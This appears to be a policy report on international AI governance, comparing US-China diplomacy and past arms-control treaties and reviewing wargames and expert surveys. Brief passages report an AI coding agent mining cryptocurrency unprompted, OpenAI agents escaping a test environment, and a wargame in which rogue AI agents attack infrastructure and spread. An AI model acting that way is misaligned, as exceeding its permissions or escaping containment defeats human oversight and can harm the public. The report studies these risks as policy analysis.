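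China and 28 other countries founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July. Most of China's partners are developing countries, according to Asia Times (2026). The organisation gives China a forum in which it is the leading power and the United States has no veto.

The two clubs could help or hurt the chances of wider rules. Countries that have agreed among themselves can offer others a ready-made text, and two blocs can sometimes negotiate more easily than 190 separate states. If the nine governments control essential supplies, they could also offer other countries access in return for good behaviour. But China has often asked for weaker chip controls as a condition for AI talks, so a pact that tightens those controls could remove one reason for it to negotiate. The clubs may also entrench incompatible standards, which the World Economic Forum used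 in 2021 to define the failure of technology governance.

### Why Washington rejects global rules

Leaders negotiate with their own citizens, legislators and officials as well as with each other, and an agreement has to be acceptable at home. Political scientists call this a two-level game. Earlier sections simplified this by treating each country as a single actor with one set of interests.

Many politicians in Washington see AI as a race that the United States is winning. When Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a global slowdown on 12 September, Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins" and that he wanted to keep the American lead. Mills reports that leading Republicans and some in the industry think regulation would weaken American companies and help China. Politicians who tell voters that the race will decide the country's future can't easily agree to slow down.

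The rewards of an AI agreement are also hard to show to voters, because nobody notices an accident that didn't happen. A farm deal has more visible results, since farmers notice when China buys more soybeans. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group pointed out that farm trade is easier to advance than AI or chips, and that a farm deal could help Trump at home after his party's losses in the November elections.

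A binding treaty would need a two-thirds majority in the US Senate, so 34 of its 100 members could block it. Presidents often avoid this vote by making political agreements on their own authority, but the next president can abandon those just as easily, which makes the commitment problem worse.

American policy can also be inconsistent. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. Bessent had earlier said he disagreed with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, over chip controls, though he played down their differences after the summit. Chinese officials may wonder whether the Treasury, which talks about shared risks, or the Commerce Department, which is restricting chip supplies, represents the president.

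The change of president from Biden to Trump clearly affected American support for multilateral agreements on AI. Biden's government signed the Bletchley declaration and the European treaty, while Trump's refused to sign the Paris statement and voted against the UN panel. The change explains less about the failure to agree limits with China, because Biden also restricted chip sales to China and his talks with Beijing produced only the statement on nuclear weapons. A president friendlier to international rules would probably sign more agreements, but China might still reject limits and the Senate might not ratify what the president signed.

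### What Beijing gains by asking for rules

China gives up little by calling for global cooperation while the United States rejects it. The contrast makes China look like the more responsible power, especially to developing countries that want a say in how AI develops. China's own AI rules mostly control online content and data, and Mills notes that they do not provide for international limits on development.

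China becomes much warier when someone proposes limits. Its state media denounced Amodei's proposed slowdown as a ploy to hold back Chinese AI. They had some grounds for suspicion, because Amodei also wanted to block sales of chip-making equipment to China and stop it from smuggling chips and using foreign data centres. One estimate in *Deep mutual distrust* puts China's computing power at a seventh of America's. Mills reports a lower estimate, between 1% and 4%, for capacity inside China. Freezing AI development while China is this far behind could lock in America's lead, which a government concerned about relative gains would refuse.

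According to Asia Times, Chinese commentators said Washington wanted AI talks because it feared China was getting ahead. American commentators could say the same about Beijing. If each side sees the other's interest in talks as a sign of weakness or a trick, the side that proposes them hurts itself politically.

China's concern about losing control of AI seems sincere. Alibaba revealed in 2025 that one of its coding agents had started mining cryptocurrency without instructions. In September 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that thousands of its agents had escaped a testing environment, a Chinese internet regulator warned about "extreme loss of control". Xue Lan, who heads the government's expert committee on AI, has said that models should not improve themselves continuously without human involvement. American researchers have similar worries, which suggests that the two governments could work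 on the problem together.

The Chinese system also makes negotiation difficult. Several agencies oversee AI, so American officials struggle to identify the right counterpart. Seth Center, who led the American team in the earlier talks, complains that Chinese diplomats keep to prepared scripts, which works poorly for a new and changing subject. Wang Yiwei of Renmin University thinks the Communist Party might create a "leading group" on AI to bring decisions together. Xi often chairs such groups, and one on AI would give the United States a counterpart with authority.

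### Companies on both sides of the argument

The leading American developers have asked for an agreement on AI while making one harder to reach. Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested that Trump and Xi should share a Nobel peace prize for a deal on AI, and he thought the deal would fit on one page. A promise to keep AI under control could be that short, but MIRI's draft treaty shows that defining a limit and checking compliance takes much more detail.

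Two days before Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic accused Chinese developers of sending users to its Claude model to capture the conversations for training. It also said that users from China's armed forces and defence companies had entered weapons plans into the model. Making these accusations public in the same fortnight as the appeals for cooperation probably made it easier for each government to distrust the other, though the complaints may be fair and a company has every right to protect itself.

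Commercial interests also conflict. Chip makers want to sell to China, while developers may want fewer chips to reach their Chinese competitors. A global rule that slowed everyone would hurt an ambitious newcomer more than an established leader. According to Chesterman, technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory but oppose specific proposals. Executives from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia attended the White House dinner for Xi in September, and calls for a safety framework circulated beforehand, but the summit produced no framework. Companies could apparently get AI onto the agenda but not determine the result.

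### How the agreements score

The table compares each agreement with the four conditions for adequate rules. The comparison is based on the security dangers an agreement might reduce, which is a harsh standard for agreements with another purpose.

| Agreement | Coverage | Membership | Compliance | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit declarations | Fair at Bletchley, poor by New Delhi | Good in New Delhi, including both AI powers | None | Good |
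| Seoul company promises | Good: severe risks from frontier models | Fair: 16 companies at first, one from mainland China | Companies judge themselves | Good |
| UN panel and dialogue | Evidence and discussion only, no military AI | Good on paper, but the United States opposes the panel | None needed | Fair |
| Council of Europe treaty | Poor: leaves out defence and national security | Poor: no China | Fair: parties report on what they have done | Poor until enough states ratify |
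| US-China incident channel | Narrow: warnings after something has gone wrong | Good: both leading AI powers | None known | Unclear until it operates |
| US-China understanding on military AI | Potentially broad, but undefined | Good for those two countries | None known | Fair |
| Nine-government supply pact | Protects technology, sets no safety limits | Good for its narrow aim | Unknown | Fair |

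The two arrangements between the United States and China fail on compliance, but this matters less for the incident channel than it would for a limit on development. A government gains little from hiding an accident that its rival might mistake for an attack. It might still hide one that would embarrass it or expose a secret project.

### Is cooperation growing or shrinking?

There is a good case that agreement between the United States and China will grow. They held no official AI talks in 2025, but in 2026 their leaders met three times, restarted the dialogue, agreed to set up an incident channel and extended their promise of human control beyond nuclear weapons. Both governments now have recent incidents to worry about, and in models of an AI race, shared danger makes restraint more attractive. An adviser to the Chinese government says China may no longer insist on linking AI talks to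 chip supplies, because its developers have released several impressive models since April. That would reduce one of the main obstacles to agreement.

Wang Zichen, of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, saw the September summit as an attempt to make stability last through regular contact between the two countries' officials and soldiers. Experts from both countries have also kept meeting unofficially. These talks rarely make news, but they could help the governments make progress quickly if their leaders wanted it.

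Those who think cooperation is shrinking can point to what the agreements contain. In 2023 governments jointly warned of catastrophe, but by 2026 the world's leading AI power had openly rejected global governance and voted against a panel of scientists. AI100, a Stanford University project that reviews AI's effects on society, concluded on 10 November that the international talks had brought no progress. Kommersant's *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* (2026) reports that AI100 found the declarations had no legal force or effect on norms, and criticised the United States and China for treating AI as a contest they must win.

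AI100 probably goes too far in denying any effect on norms. Companies in several countries published safety policies after the Seoul summit, and governments built testing institutes after the Bletchley summit. Those institutes have been renamed but still do useful work, such as Britain's tests of AI models' hacking ability. But AI100 is right that no declaration has obliged a government to do anything it didn't want to do.

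The progress between Washington and Beijing is also fragile. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but Trump's term ends in January 2029. The trade truce was due to expire even sooner, on 10 January 2027. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought that the new chip restrictions, an unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington could damage relations. The AI talks began as part of the trade negotiations, so a quarrel over tariffs could end them.

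On balance, worldwide rule-making has weakened since 2023, while contact between the United States and China, the two most important countries, has grown from almost nothing. The growing contact matters more for preventing a crisis, but so far the two countries have only set up ways to talk about dangerous AI and have not agreed to build less of it. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. A published definition of a reportable incident, with named officials to receive the alerts, would be better evidence of progress than another statement that people should stay in control.

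## What do earlier dangerous technologies show?

The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, but no worldwide treaty limited nuclear weapons until 1963. Earlier technologies offer evidence on both parts of the warning about AI. Their history suggests whether AI rules might come soon enough, based on how long governments took to agree rules before, and how much the absence of rules matters, based on what happened when there were none or when states broke them.

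The table below covers six technologies. Nuclear weapons have two rows because separate treaties cover their testing and their spread. Each row measures the time from the first clear warning by governments or scientists until the first worldwide treaty to limit testing, production or possession took legal effect. Treaties that only restricted use in war are excluded.

| Technology | First warning | Treaty in force | Gap | Who stayed out | How others checked | What happened without rules, or when states broke them |
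|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests above ground | 1945 | 1963 | 18 years | France, China | Each state's own sensors | France tested in the air until 1974, China until 1980 |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | 1945 | 1970 | 25 years | India, Israel, Pakistan; North Korea left | International inspectors at civilian sites | All four built bombs |
| Biological weapons | 1925 | 1975 | 50 years | Israel and a few others | No inspectors | The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme |
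| Chemical weapons | 1899 | 1997 | 98 years | Egypt, Israel, North Korea | International inspectors | Iraq used gas in the 1980s, Syria after joining in 2013 |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | 1974 | 1989 | 15 years | Eventually nobody | National reports and air measurements | Illegal emissions rose, then fell after scientists exposed them |
| Landmines | 1980 | 1999 | 19 years | United States, Russia, China, India | National reports | Russia mined Ukraine; five members left |
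| Hacking by states | 1998 | None | 28 years so far | No treaty to join | No agreed system | Hackers cut power in Ukraine and did billions of dollars of damage |

Among these earlier technologies, the shortest gap between the first clear official warning and a treaty entering into force is 15 years, and the median is 25. If the 2023 Bletchley summit was the first such warning about frontier AI, a treaty would enter into force in 2038 after the shortest gap, or in 2048 after the median one. The autonomous weapons talks fit this pattern, since they may take 18 years or more to produce a binding protocol.

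The measured time it takes to get rules in place depends heavily on the starting date. A worldwide campaign against landmines began in 1992, only seven years before the treaty took effect. Scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer in 1985, and rules were in force four years later. Governments can evidently move quickly once harm is visible, but acting only then may be too late for AI.

### Nuclear weapons

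In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. Under it, an international authority would control all dangerous nuclear work, starting with the uranium mines, and no country could veto the punishment of a country that broke the rules. The United States would give up its bombs once the system worked. The Soviet Union wanted to ban the bombs first and set up controls later.

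Each side proposed that the other take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its bomb programme while the United States was still armed. Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would have disarmed before anyone could inspect Soviet laboratories. The Soviet Union abstained when Baruch's plan came to a vote that December, and it tested its own bomb in 1949. A deal to stop AI development would raise the same question of who gives up what first, because one country leads and the other is catching up.

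Talks on banning nuclear tests began in 1958 and stalled over how to check for underground explosions. In July 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, American, British and Soviet negotiators finished a treaty in about ten days by leaving out underground tests. The treaty banned tests in the air, under water and in space, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. Radioactive fallout decreased, but underground testing and the arms race continued.

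The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to work towards disarmament. Joseph Nye, a former US assistant secretary of defence, writes in Arab News' *AI demands new thinking when it comes to national security* (2024) that the treaty now has 191 members. He adds that the leading nuclear exporters agreed in 1978 to restrain sales of their most sensitive technology, despite the Cold War.

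In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine do. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason, because many countries also relied on American protection or found the bomb too expensive. Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance. The treaty is therefore a good precedent for a deal between the United States and China to keep dangerous AI from spreading, but a poor one for a deal to slow the two leaders themselves, because it let the superpowers keep building nuclear weapons.

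The United States and the Soviet Union eventually destroyed a whole class of weapon, their intermediate-range missiles. Coe and Vaynman describe two rounds of talks. In the first, between 1980 and 1983, the United States demanded inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials later realised that they couldn't accept such inspections of their own factories either. In the second, the United States proposed access to a single production site, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing how permitted missiles worked. The two countries signed a treaty banning the missiles in December 1987.

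That treaty ended in 2019 when the United States withdrew, blaming Russian cheating that American officials had first publicly alleged in 2014. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, complains that Washington is usually reluctant to act on its opponents' violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. The five-year delay gives this complaint some support, and it shows that detecting violations achieves little if nobody responds to them.

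### Biological and chemical weapons

States agreed to ban biological weapons in 1972. According to Nye, most experts at the time thought the weapons were of little use because a disease could spread back to the attacker's side. The convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to write it and then secretly expanded its own programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992.

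The ban may still have done some good. CBW Events, a British website that follows these negotiations, credits the convention with a major part in keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread over the past half-century. A rule without inspections may influence the many governments that were never very interested in a weapon but fail to stop a powerful government that badly wants it, and governments of the second kind matter more for AI.

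Members are still trying to strengthen the convention. A working group ended its ninth session in August 2026 with only a short procedural report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The group's final session was due to start on 7 December, 51 years after the convention took effect.

The first modern rules on poison gas failed because of their wording. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* that delegates at The Hague in 1899 banned gas-filled projectiles but did not mention canisters. Germany used this loophole in 1915, when its soldiers opened canisters of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas to the enemy. Gas killed about 90,000 soldiers in the First World War.

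In 1925, states banned the use of gas in war but did not provide for inspections. In the Second World War, Nazi Germany murdered huge numbers of people with gas but did not use it against armies that could retaliate with gas. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that armies hold back mainly because they fear retaliation, and that the legal status of an agreement has little or no effect on its success.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, added inspectors and a ban on possession. By 2023 its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. Syria joined in 2013 and then used chemical weapons again, in attacks that investigators exposed but could not stop.

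The larger secret programme occurred under the biological convention, which has no inspectors, but the lack of inspection may not be the reason. The conventions began 22 years apart, and the Soviet Union had collapsed before the chemical one opened for signature. Inspectors might also have missed biological weapons, because the equipment used to make them has civilian uses too.

### Ozone, landmines and hacking

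In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol to limit these gases is the most successful agreement in the table. A few companies made most of the CFCs. The largest, DuPont, could expect to sell substitutes and came to support international limits in 1986. The protocol's members restricted trade with countries that stayed out and helped poorer countries pay to phase out CFCs.

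Scientists can also measure CFCs in the air. In 2018 they reported new emissions of a banned gas, and they later traced much of the gas to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese government took action. Foreign scientists could not find a secret AI project this way, because it leaves no chemical in the atmosphere.

The landmine treaty shows that a country may give up a weapon without its rivals while it feels safe, but may change its mind because of how its neighbours behave. Middle-sized countries and campaigners wrote the treaty without the largest military powers, and its members have destroyed tens of millions of stored mines. But between December 2025 and February 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left because they feared Russia, which had never joined.

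Hacking is the closest precedent for AI and the least encouraging one. Russia raised the subject at the UN in 1998, but voluntary norms, including one against damaging critical infrastructure, came only in July 2015. Five months later, hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 customers in Ukraine. In 2017 the NotPetya attack spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and caused about $10 billion in damage. The United States has charged Russian military intelligence officers over both attacks. A binding treaty might not have stopped a government that had ignored a voluntary norm, but it might have made other countries more willing to punish Russia.

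Rules have worked best where outsiders could see a breach and states could give up the activity without losing much. Universal membership has been less important, since the test ban reduced fallout even though France and China did not join. The table gives weaker support to the claim that a lack of rules is itself a threat. Gas, mines and hacking did great harm when strong rules were lacking, but some of the worst conduct was already illegal.

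### How often do rivals agree?

The seven rows are too few and too famous to show how often arms control happens. In *Enemies in Agreement* (February 2026), Vaynman counts about 225 agreements since 1713, or about one every 17 months. They are slightly more common than wars between states.

Vaynman's definition covers any formal agreement between actual or potential enemies that restrains their weapons or military activities to make war less likely, less destructive or cheaper to prepare for. It includes treaties that limit missiles, treaties that set up demilitarised zones, and the Treaty of Versailles, which the winners of the First World War imposed on Germany. So fewer than 225 of the agreements were made freely between two equal rivals, as one between the United States and China would have to be.

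We also can't calculate a success rate from the count without knowing the number of opportunities. If there were 20 pairs of rivals in a typical year, 225 agreements would mean one for every 28 years that a pair spent as rivals. With 100 pairs, it would be one for every 139 years. A treaty with many members covers many pairs at once, which would shorten these intervals.

Coe and Vaynman use military spending to measure how rare arms control agreements are. In 2016 the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces, and agreements limited almost none of that spending. The arms races they study, between the great powers before the Second World War, between the Cold War superpowers, and between Iraq and the United States, account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, yet these rivals made very few agreements.

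*Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe*, a study of 22 European cases since the First World War, finds that agreements, once made, are more likely to fail when great-power rivals limit their national forces, and also when such rivals do not delegate tasks under the agreement. Twenty-two cases are too few to settle the matter, but the finding suggests that the American and Chinese arrangements on AI may be at risk, because they so far have no independent body to run them.

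Vaynman also argues that political upheaval in a rival country can make a deal more likely, because a government that was sure its rival would cheat becomes less sure and may decide a deal is worth the risk if monitoring is strict. The 1987 missile treaty came after a change of leader in Moscow and a political crisis in Washington. If she is right, a change of leadership in Washington or Beijing could create an opening for a deal on AI, even if neither government trusts the other.

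For *Evolution of Treaties*, Bennett (2025) studied 10 treaties and interviewed 21 negotiators and other experts. Most of the treaties took decades to prepare and then had to wait for a political opening. The Partial Test Ban Treaty was concluded in ten days in Moscow in 1963, after nearly five years of talks. Developing ways to check compliance with AI agreements could therefore be worthwhile even while nobody wants to sign one.

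### Does AI resemble these technologies?

Scharre and Lamberth judge a proposed limit by its desirability and its feasibility. Desirability depends on a weapon's military value relative to how horrible or destabilising it is. Feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether states can comply with it and check on each other, and how many states have to join. AI does badly on most of these criteria because it has great military value, many actors can use it, and "no AI" is a much vaguer rule than "no gas".

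Scharre and Lamberth compare a ban on military AI to a ban on industrialisation in the late 19th century. Armies could not have fought without railways or factories, but governments did ban some products of industry, such as exploding bullets. This precedent supports limits on particular uses of AI. It is less encouraging for people who fear superintelligence, because the danger they want to prevent comes from general ability.

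In their essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. A technology falls into this zone if its civilian and military forms look alike and it is so widely used that inspectors would learn many unrelated secrets. They draw on their earlier study of 24 military technologies, which they divided into 29 cases because some technologies changed over time. Five cases fell into the dead zone: hacking tools, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, and satellites since about 1970. Only biotechnology produced a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors.

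In 1978 the United States and the Soviet Union began talks on banning weapons that attack satellites. The Soviet negotiators kept asking for the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, because a spacecraft that can repair a satellite can also damage one. The Americans replied that the shuttle was civilian but could not find a way to prove it. These talks failed, as did two later rounds in the 1980s.

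A technology can also become easier to control. In the early 1960s, space rockets and nuclear missiles stood on similar launch pads. By the 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, which Vaynman and Volpe think made them easier to control. Coe and Vaynman attribute the missile limits of the 1970s to the arrival of spy satellites. Both changes happened in the same years, so this case can't show which mattered more. If the silos mattered, that supports Vaynman and Volpe's proposal to run military AI on distinct hardware.

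Vaynman and Volpe reject the idea of an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit civilian nuclear plants. Those inspectors learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from nuclear plants, but they expected little military damage beyond that. By contrast, an inspector who could examine a leading AI model might learn about many of a country's weapons and industries at once.

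This objection is stronger against inspecting models than against counting chips. The most advanced chips still depend on TSMC and ASML, and they resemble enriched uranium in that few can make them and nobody can copy them. Vaynman and Volpe point to the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek despite American export controls, but they go too far in saying that AI lacks the choke points found in technologies that depend on rare materials or specialised factories.

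A trained model is more like a hacking tool than nuclear material, because anyone who has the file can copy it. Some nuclear precedents are encouraging for rules on chips, but the closer precedent for rules on models is cyberspace, which is discouraging. The nuclear comparison for chips also weakens over time, because developers need fewer chips each year to train a model of a given ability, while a bomb still needs several kilograms of uranium or plutonium.

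The role of private companies makes agreement harder, but earlier treaties also involved them. DuPont's support helped the Montreal Protocol, and chemical companies accepted inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention after pressing for protection of their trade secrets. But DuPont could replace one product with another, while a limit on frontier AI would restrict the main product that Anthropic and OpenAI sell.

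Fast progress also makes rules outdated. The delegates of 1899 tried to regulate new weapons but misjudged how armies would use them. Scharre and Lamberth advise governments to base early rules on a weapon's purpose instead of technical details. They cite the ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently, which still allows lasers that dazzle temporarily. MIRI's draft treaty instead sets a technical limit on the number of calculations used to train an AI.

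In *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, Maas draws three lessons from nuclear weapons. The first is that shared norms can slow the spread of a weapon once they are built into institutions. The second is that organised groups of experts can persuade governments to negotiate, as scientists did in the 1960s by arguing that missile defences would speed up the arms race. The third is that complex, tightly connected systems produce what sociologists call "normal accidents", which happen even when operators are careful. An agreement that keeps a person in charge of military AI may therefore not prevent an accident.

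McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, reports that critics see nuclear comparisons as a distraction from what is new about AI, and notes that several nuclear treaties have collapsed in recent years. The comparison is most useful for understanding the politics of an agreement, such as who disarms first or what the leaders offer everyone else, and much less useful for working out how to monitor software. Few contributors to the collection by Kreps and colleagues would use the old treaties as a model, and its editors report broad agreement that traditional arms control is poorly suited to AGI.

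### Missing cases and good luck

The historical record over-represents technologies that governments at least discussed limiting, because a weapon that nobody proposed to limit leaves no failed negotiations to study. Kreps reduces this problem in *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* with a dataset of agreements proposed since 1945, whether or not they took effect. But the dataset can't include ideas that officials dropped before proposing them. Bennett chose treaties partly for their many members and high rates of compliance, so his study can show how successful treaties came about but not what separates them from failures.

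These gaps make arms control look more common than it is. Other gaps make it look less common, because informal restraint can leave few records and would not appear in a list of treaties. Scharre and Lamberth note that the superpowers held back from neutron bombs without any formal agreement. In the First World War, Germany withdrew a saw-edged bayonet after reports that enemy troops were torturing and killing soldiers caught with it.

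A treaty can also look successful because it bans something states had little interest in doing. States have kept weapons off the Moon, where such weapons would have had little military value. High compliance with a treaty like this is weak evidence that governments would obey limits on AI, a technology they want very much.

The lack of a nuclear war since 1945 is also hard to interpret because it may partly reflect luck. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. A different officer might have passed the warning on to leaders, who would have had only minutes to respond.

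If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% in every year since the Soviet Union's first test in 1949, the chance of getting through all 77 years without one would have been 0.99⁷⁷, or about 46%. At 2% a year it would have been 21%, and at 5% only 2%. The absence of nuclear war is therefore good evidence against a yearly risk of 5%, but weak evidence on whether the risk was 1% or close to zero. We also can't tell from it how much of the safety came from treaties, fear of retaliation or luck. And however high the risk was, survivors could never find a nuclear war that killed everyone in their own past.

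AI has a much shorter record. Even if the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe had been 10% since the Bletchley summit, the world would have had a 73% chance of reaching late 2026 without one.

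## How much can games, surveys and scenarios tell us?

Frontier AI has too short a history to settle whether states will agree on rules, or what will happen if they don't. Researchers therefore run crisis games with officials and survey experts about 2035, and think tanks write scenarios. These methods can show what informed people believe and where their plans are weak, but they are much worse at predicting what governments will do.

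### Acting out an AI race

In a tabletop game called Intelligence Rising, players play the American and Chinese governments and developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Facilitators have described patterns that recurred across 43 games over four years. Racing made the simulated world less stable, and an unexpected crisis could abruptly change the course of a game. Players did reach international agreements, but these came under strain, which fits the commitment problem better than the idea that rivals can't agree at all.

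Facilitators' accounts are better evidence that an outcome is possible than of how common it is, because people remember dramatic games best. Game designers also have to decide how dangerous an AI race is. If the rules punish racing, players will learn that racing is dangerous, whether or not it is in reality.

RAND runs a separate series called Day After AGI exercises. Each lasts two hours and has 10 to 16 players, who usually act as senior members of the National Security Council, which advises the American president on security. They face a crisis set 12 to 18 months ahead, discuss options from their fictional staff, and then get news that usually makes the crisis worse. The team had completed 52 runs using nine scenarios by October 2025, according to RAND's Rich Girven. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* gives a later total in the hundreds.

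*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Players first learned that China was starting a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. They then heard that an American company claimed to have reached AGI already and wanted government help. Players who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American work or hinder China's. Those who worried most about the technology's dangers were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Players therefore gave opposite advice in response to the same news, much as different beliefs about the danger changed the best choice in the payoff tables.

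Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage were more willing to accept actions that could destabilise relations with China. They also wanted to move faster than normal government procedures allow, which would leave less time to find out whether the advantage was real.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of Robot Insurgency. The story begins when a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible until a week later, when investigators find that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading through computer systems worldwide.

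Players wanted different responses depending on whom they blamed:

| Suspected attacker | What players thought the United States should do |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and prepare for Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan |
| Terrorists | Build a broad coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI | Cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks |

The first and third responses conflict, because a government can't easily mobilise against China while asking for its help. The exercise therefore makes a good case for the incident channel the two countries agreed in September 2026, since an early and believable message could help each government work out which kind of crisis it faced. Players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was to blame, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres the attackers might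 have entered.

But Robot Insurgency can't show whether China would cooperate, because every player was on the American side. Current or former American officials filled 17 of the 50 places in the four runs, and analysts the other 33. In one run, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. They aren't the people who would make the decision, and they risked nothing by being wrong, though their instincts may be sound.

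Four runs are also very few. If three in ten such groups would refuse to cooperate with China even against a rogue AI, there is still a 24% chance (0.7⁴) that four groups in a row would all cooperate, so a researcher could easily miss the disagreement. Smith and colleagues also made small changes to the scenario and the options between runs to sharpen the discussion. They say they need many more runs of one scenario before judging which policies are best. The largest set of runs so far is in the *Infinite Potential* report on biological risk by Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), who put 119 people through ten exercises about an AI-generated virus that escapes by accident and causes a pandemic.

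A different design could test the second part of the warning, that missing rules are a threat in themselves. Half the groups, chosen at random, would play a crisis with a treaty and inspectors already in place, and the other half would play the same crisis without them. In each group, one team would play the United States and another, ideally made up of Chinese experts, would play China. Comparing the two halves would show how much the treaty changed players' choices, which none of the scenario sets discussed earlier can show. It wouldn't show whether real governments would keep the treaty.

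### What experts expect

Surveys reach more people than games, though each person gives the problem much less thought. For *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal surveyed members of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, and of a network of similar institutes abroad. In *Global Foresight 2036*, the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, reports the views of 447 strategists and foresight specialists from its network.

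| | Brandt and Segal | Atlantic Council |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 30 April to 16 June 2026 | November and December 2025 |
| Responses | 362, of which 237 covered every section | 447 |
| Location | 84% based in North America | About half American, 18% from the Global South |
| Age | 41% were 65 or older | About three-quarters were over 50 |
| International order | More than 80% expect AI governance to have low coherence in 2035 | 71% expect the UN to lose influence by 2036, 6% expect it to gain |

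Brandt and Segal asked people to place a slider between a world where each major country has its own competing AI framework and one where all of them follow common rules with means of enforcement, which scored 100. The median answer was 29, and just over half of respondents chose a score below 30.

A score of 29 reflects how coherent the respondent expects governance to be, rather than a 29% chance of a treaty. Someone who is certain of a patchwork of weak agreements might choose 29, and so might someone who expects either a strong treaty or nothing at all. The survey is good evidence that these experts are pessimistic, but it doesn't estimate how likely adequate rules are.

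Experts split into two camps over how many actors will be able to build frontier AI in 2035. About 46% expected two or three, while 54% expected dozens, and only 10% chose a score near the middle. Among those aged 35 to 49, 61% expected only two or three, compared with 32% of those aged 65 or older. The disagreement matters for rules because an agreement among three developers would need a very different design from one among dozens.

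Brandt and Segal then asked how particular events would change these expectations. To their surprise, 43% of respondents said a binding international treaty would concentrate AI capability in fewer hands. Brandt and Segal suggest that these respondents may have been thinking of Cold War arms control, which limited how many countries had the most dangerous weapons. That reading makes sense, because a nonproliferation deal between the United States and China would shut everyone else out.

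This result suggests why poorer countries might be wary of a treaty written by the leading AI powers. In the same survey, slightly more than half expected AI's economic gains to go to a few people in the richest economies. The result doesn't show that 43% of experts oppose a treaty, because some of them may think AI would be safer with fewer developers.

More than 70% of respondents said a binding treaty would make governance more coherent. This is almost true by definition, so it is surprising that the figure isn't closer to 100%. Some respondents may have been thinking of treaties that countries sign and then ignore. More than 70% also thought a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent, and only 9% thought it would have little effect. Scenario writers often share this belief that disaster brings agreement, but it could still be wrong, however many people hold it.

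The AI break-ins that came to light after the survey closed were a mild test of how governments react. The United States and China agreed on an incident channel, but Trump was still warning against regulation in November. The break-ins hurt few people, so we can't infer from them how governments would react to something much worse.

The largest group of experts thought a deal between the United States and China was the most likely start to a binding agreement among many countries. Just over half of all the experts thought a conflict between those two countries would fragment governance. These views fit the diplomatic record, in which Washington and Beijing have made some progress while wider talks have weakened.

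### Whose opinions are these?

We can learn little about opinion in China from either survey. One of the Atlantic Council's 447 respondents was a Chinese citizen, and 3% of the respondents to the other survey who gave a location were based in East Asia and the Pacific. Any serious agreement needs Beijing's consent, so having so few Chinese respondents is a bigger problem than the usual one of having too many Americans.

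Survey answers vary with where respondents come from. In the Atlantic Council survey, 76% of respondents from the Global South expected China to be the leading economic power in 2036, compared with 54% of other respondents. More than half of the Global South group came from Latin America and the Caribbean, so its answers may not represent African or Asian opinion.

Only 39% of respondents to Brandt and Segal's survey rated their knowledge of technical AI developments at four or five out of five, while 73% rated their knowledge of international relations that highly. The respondents are therefore better placed to judge whether governments will cooperate than how capable AI will be in ten years.

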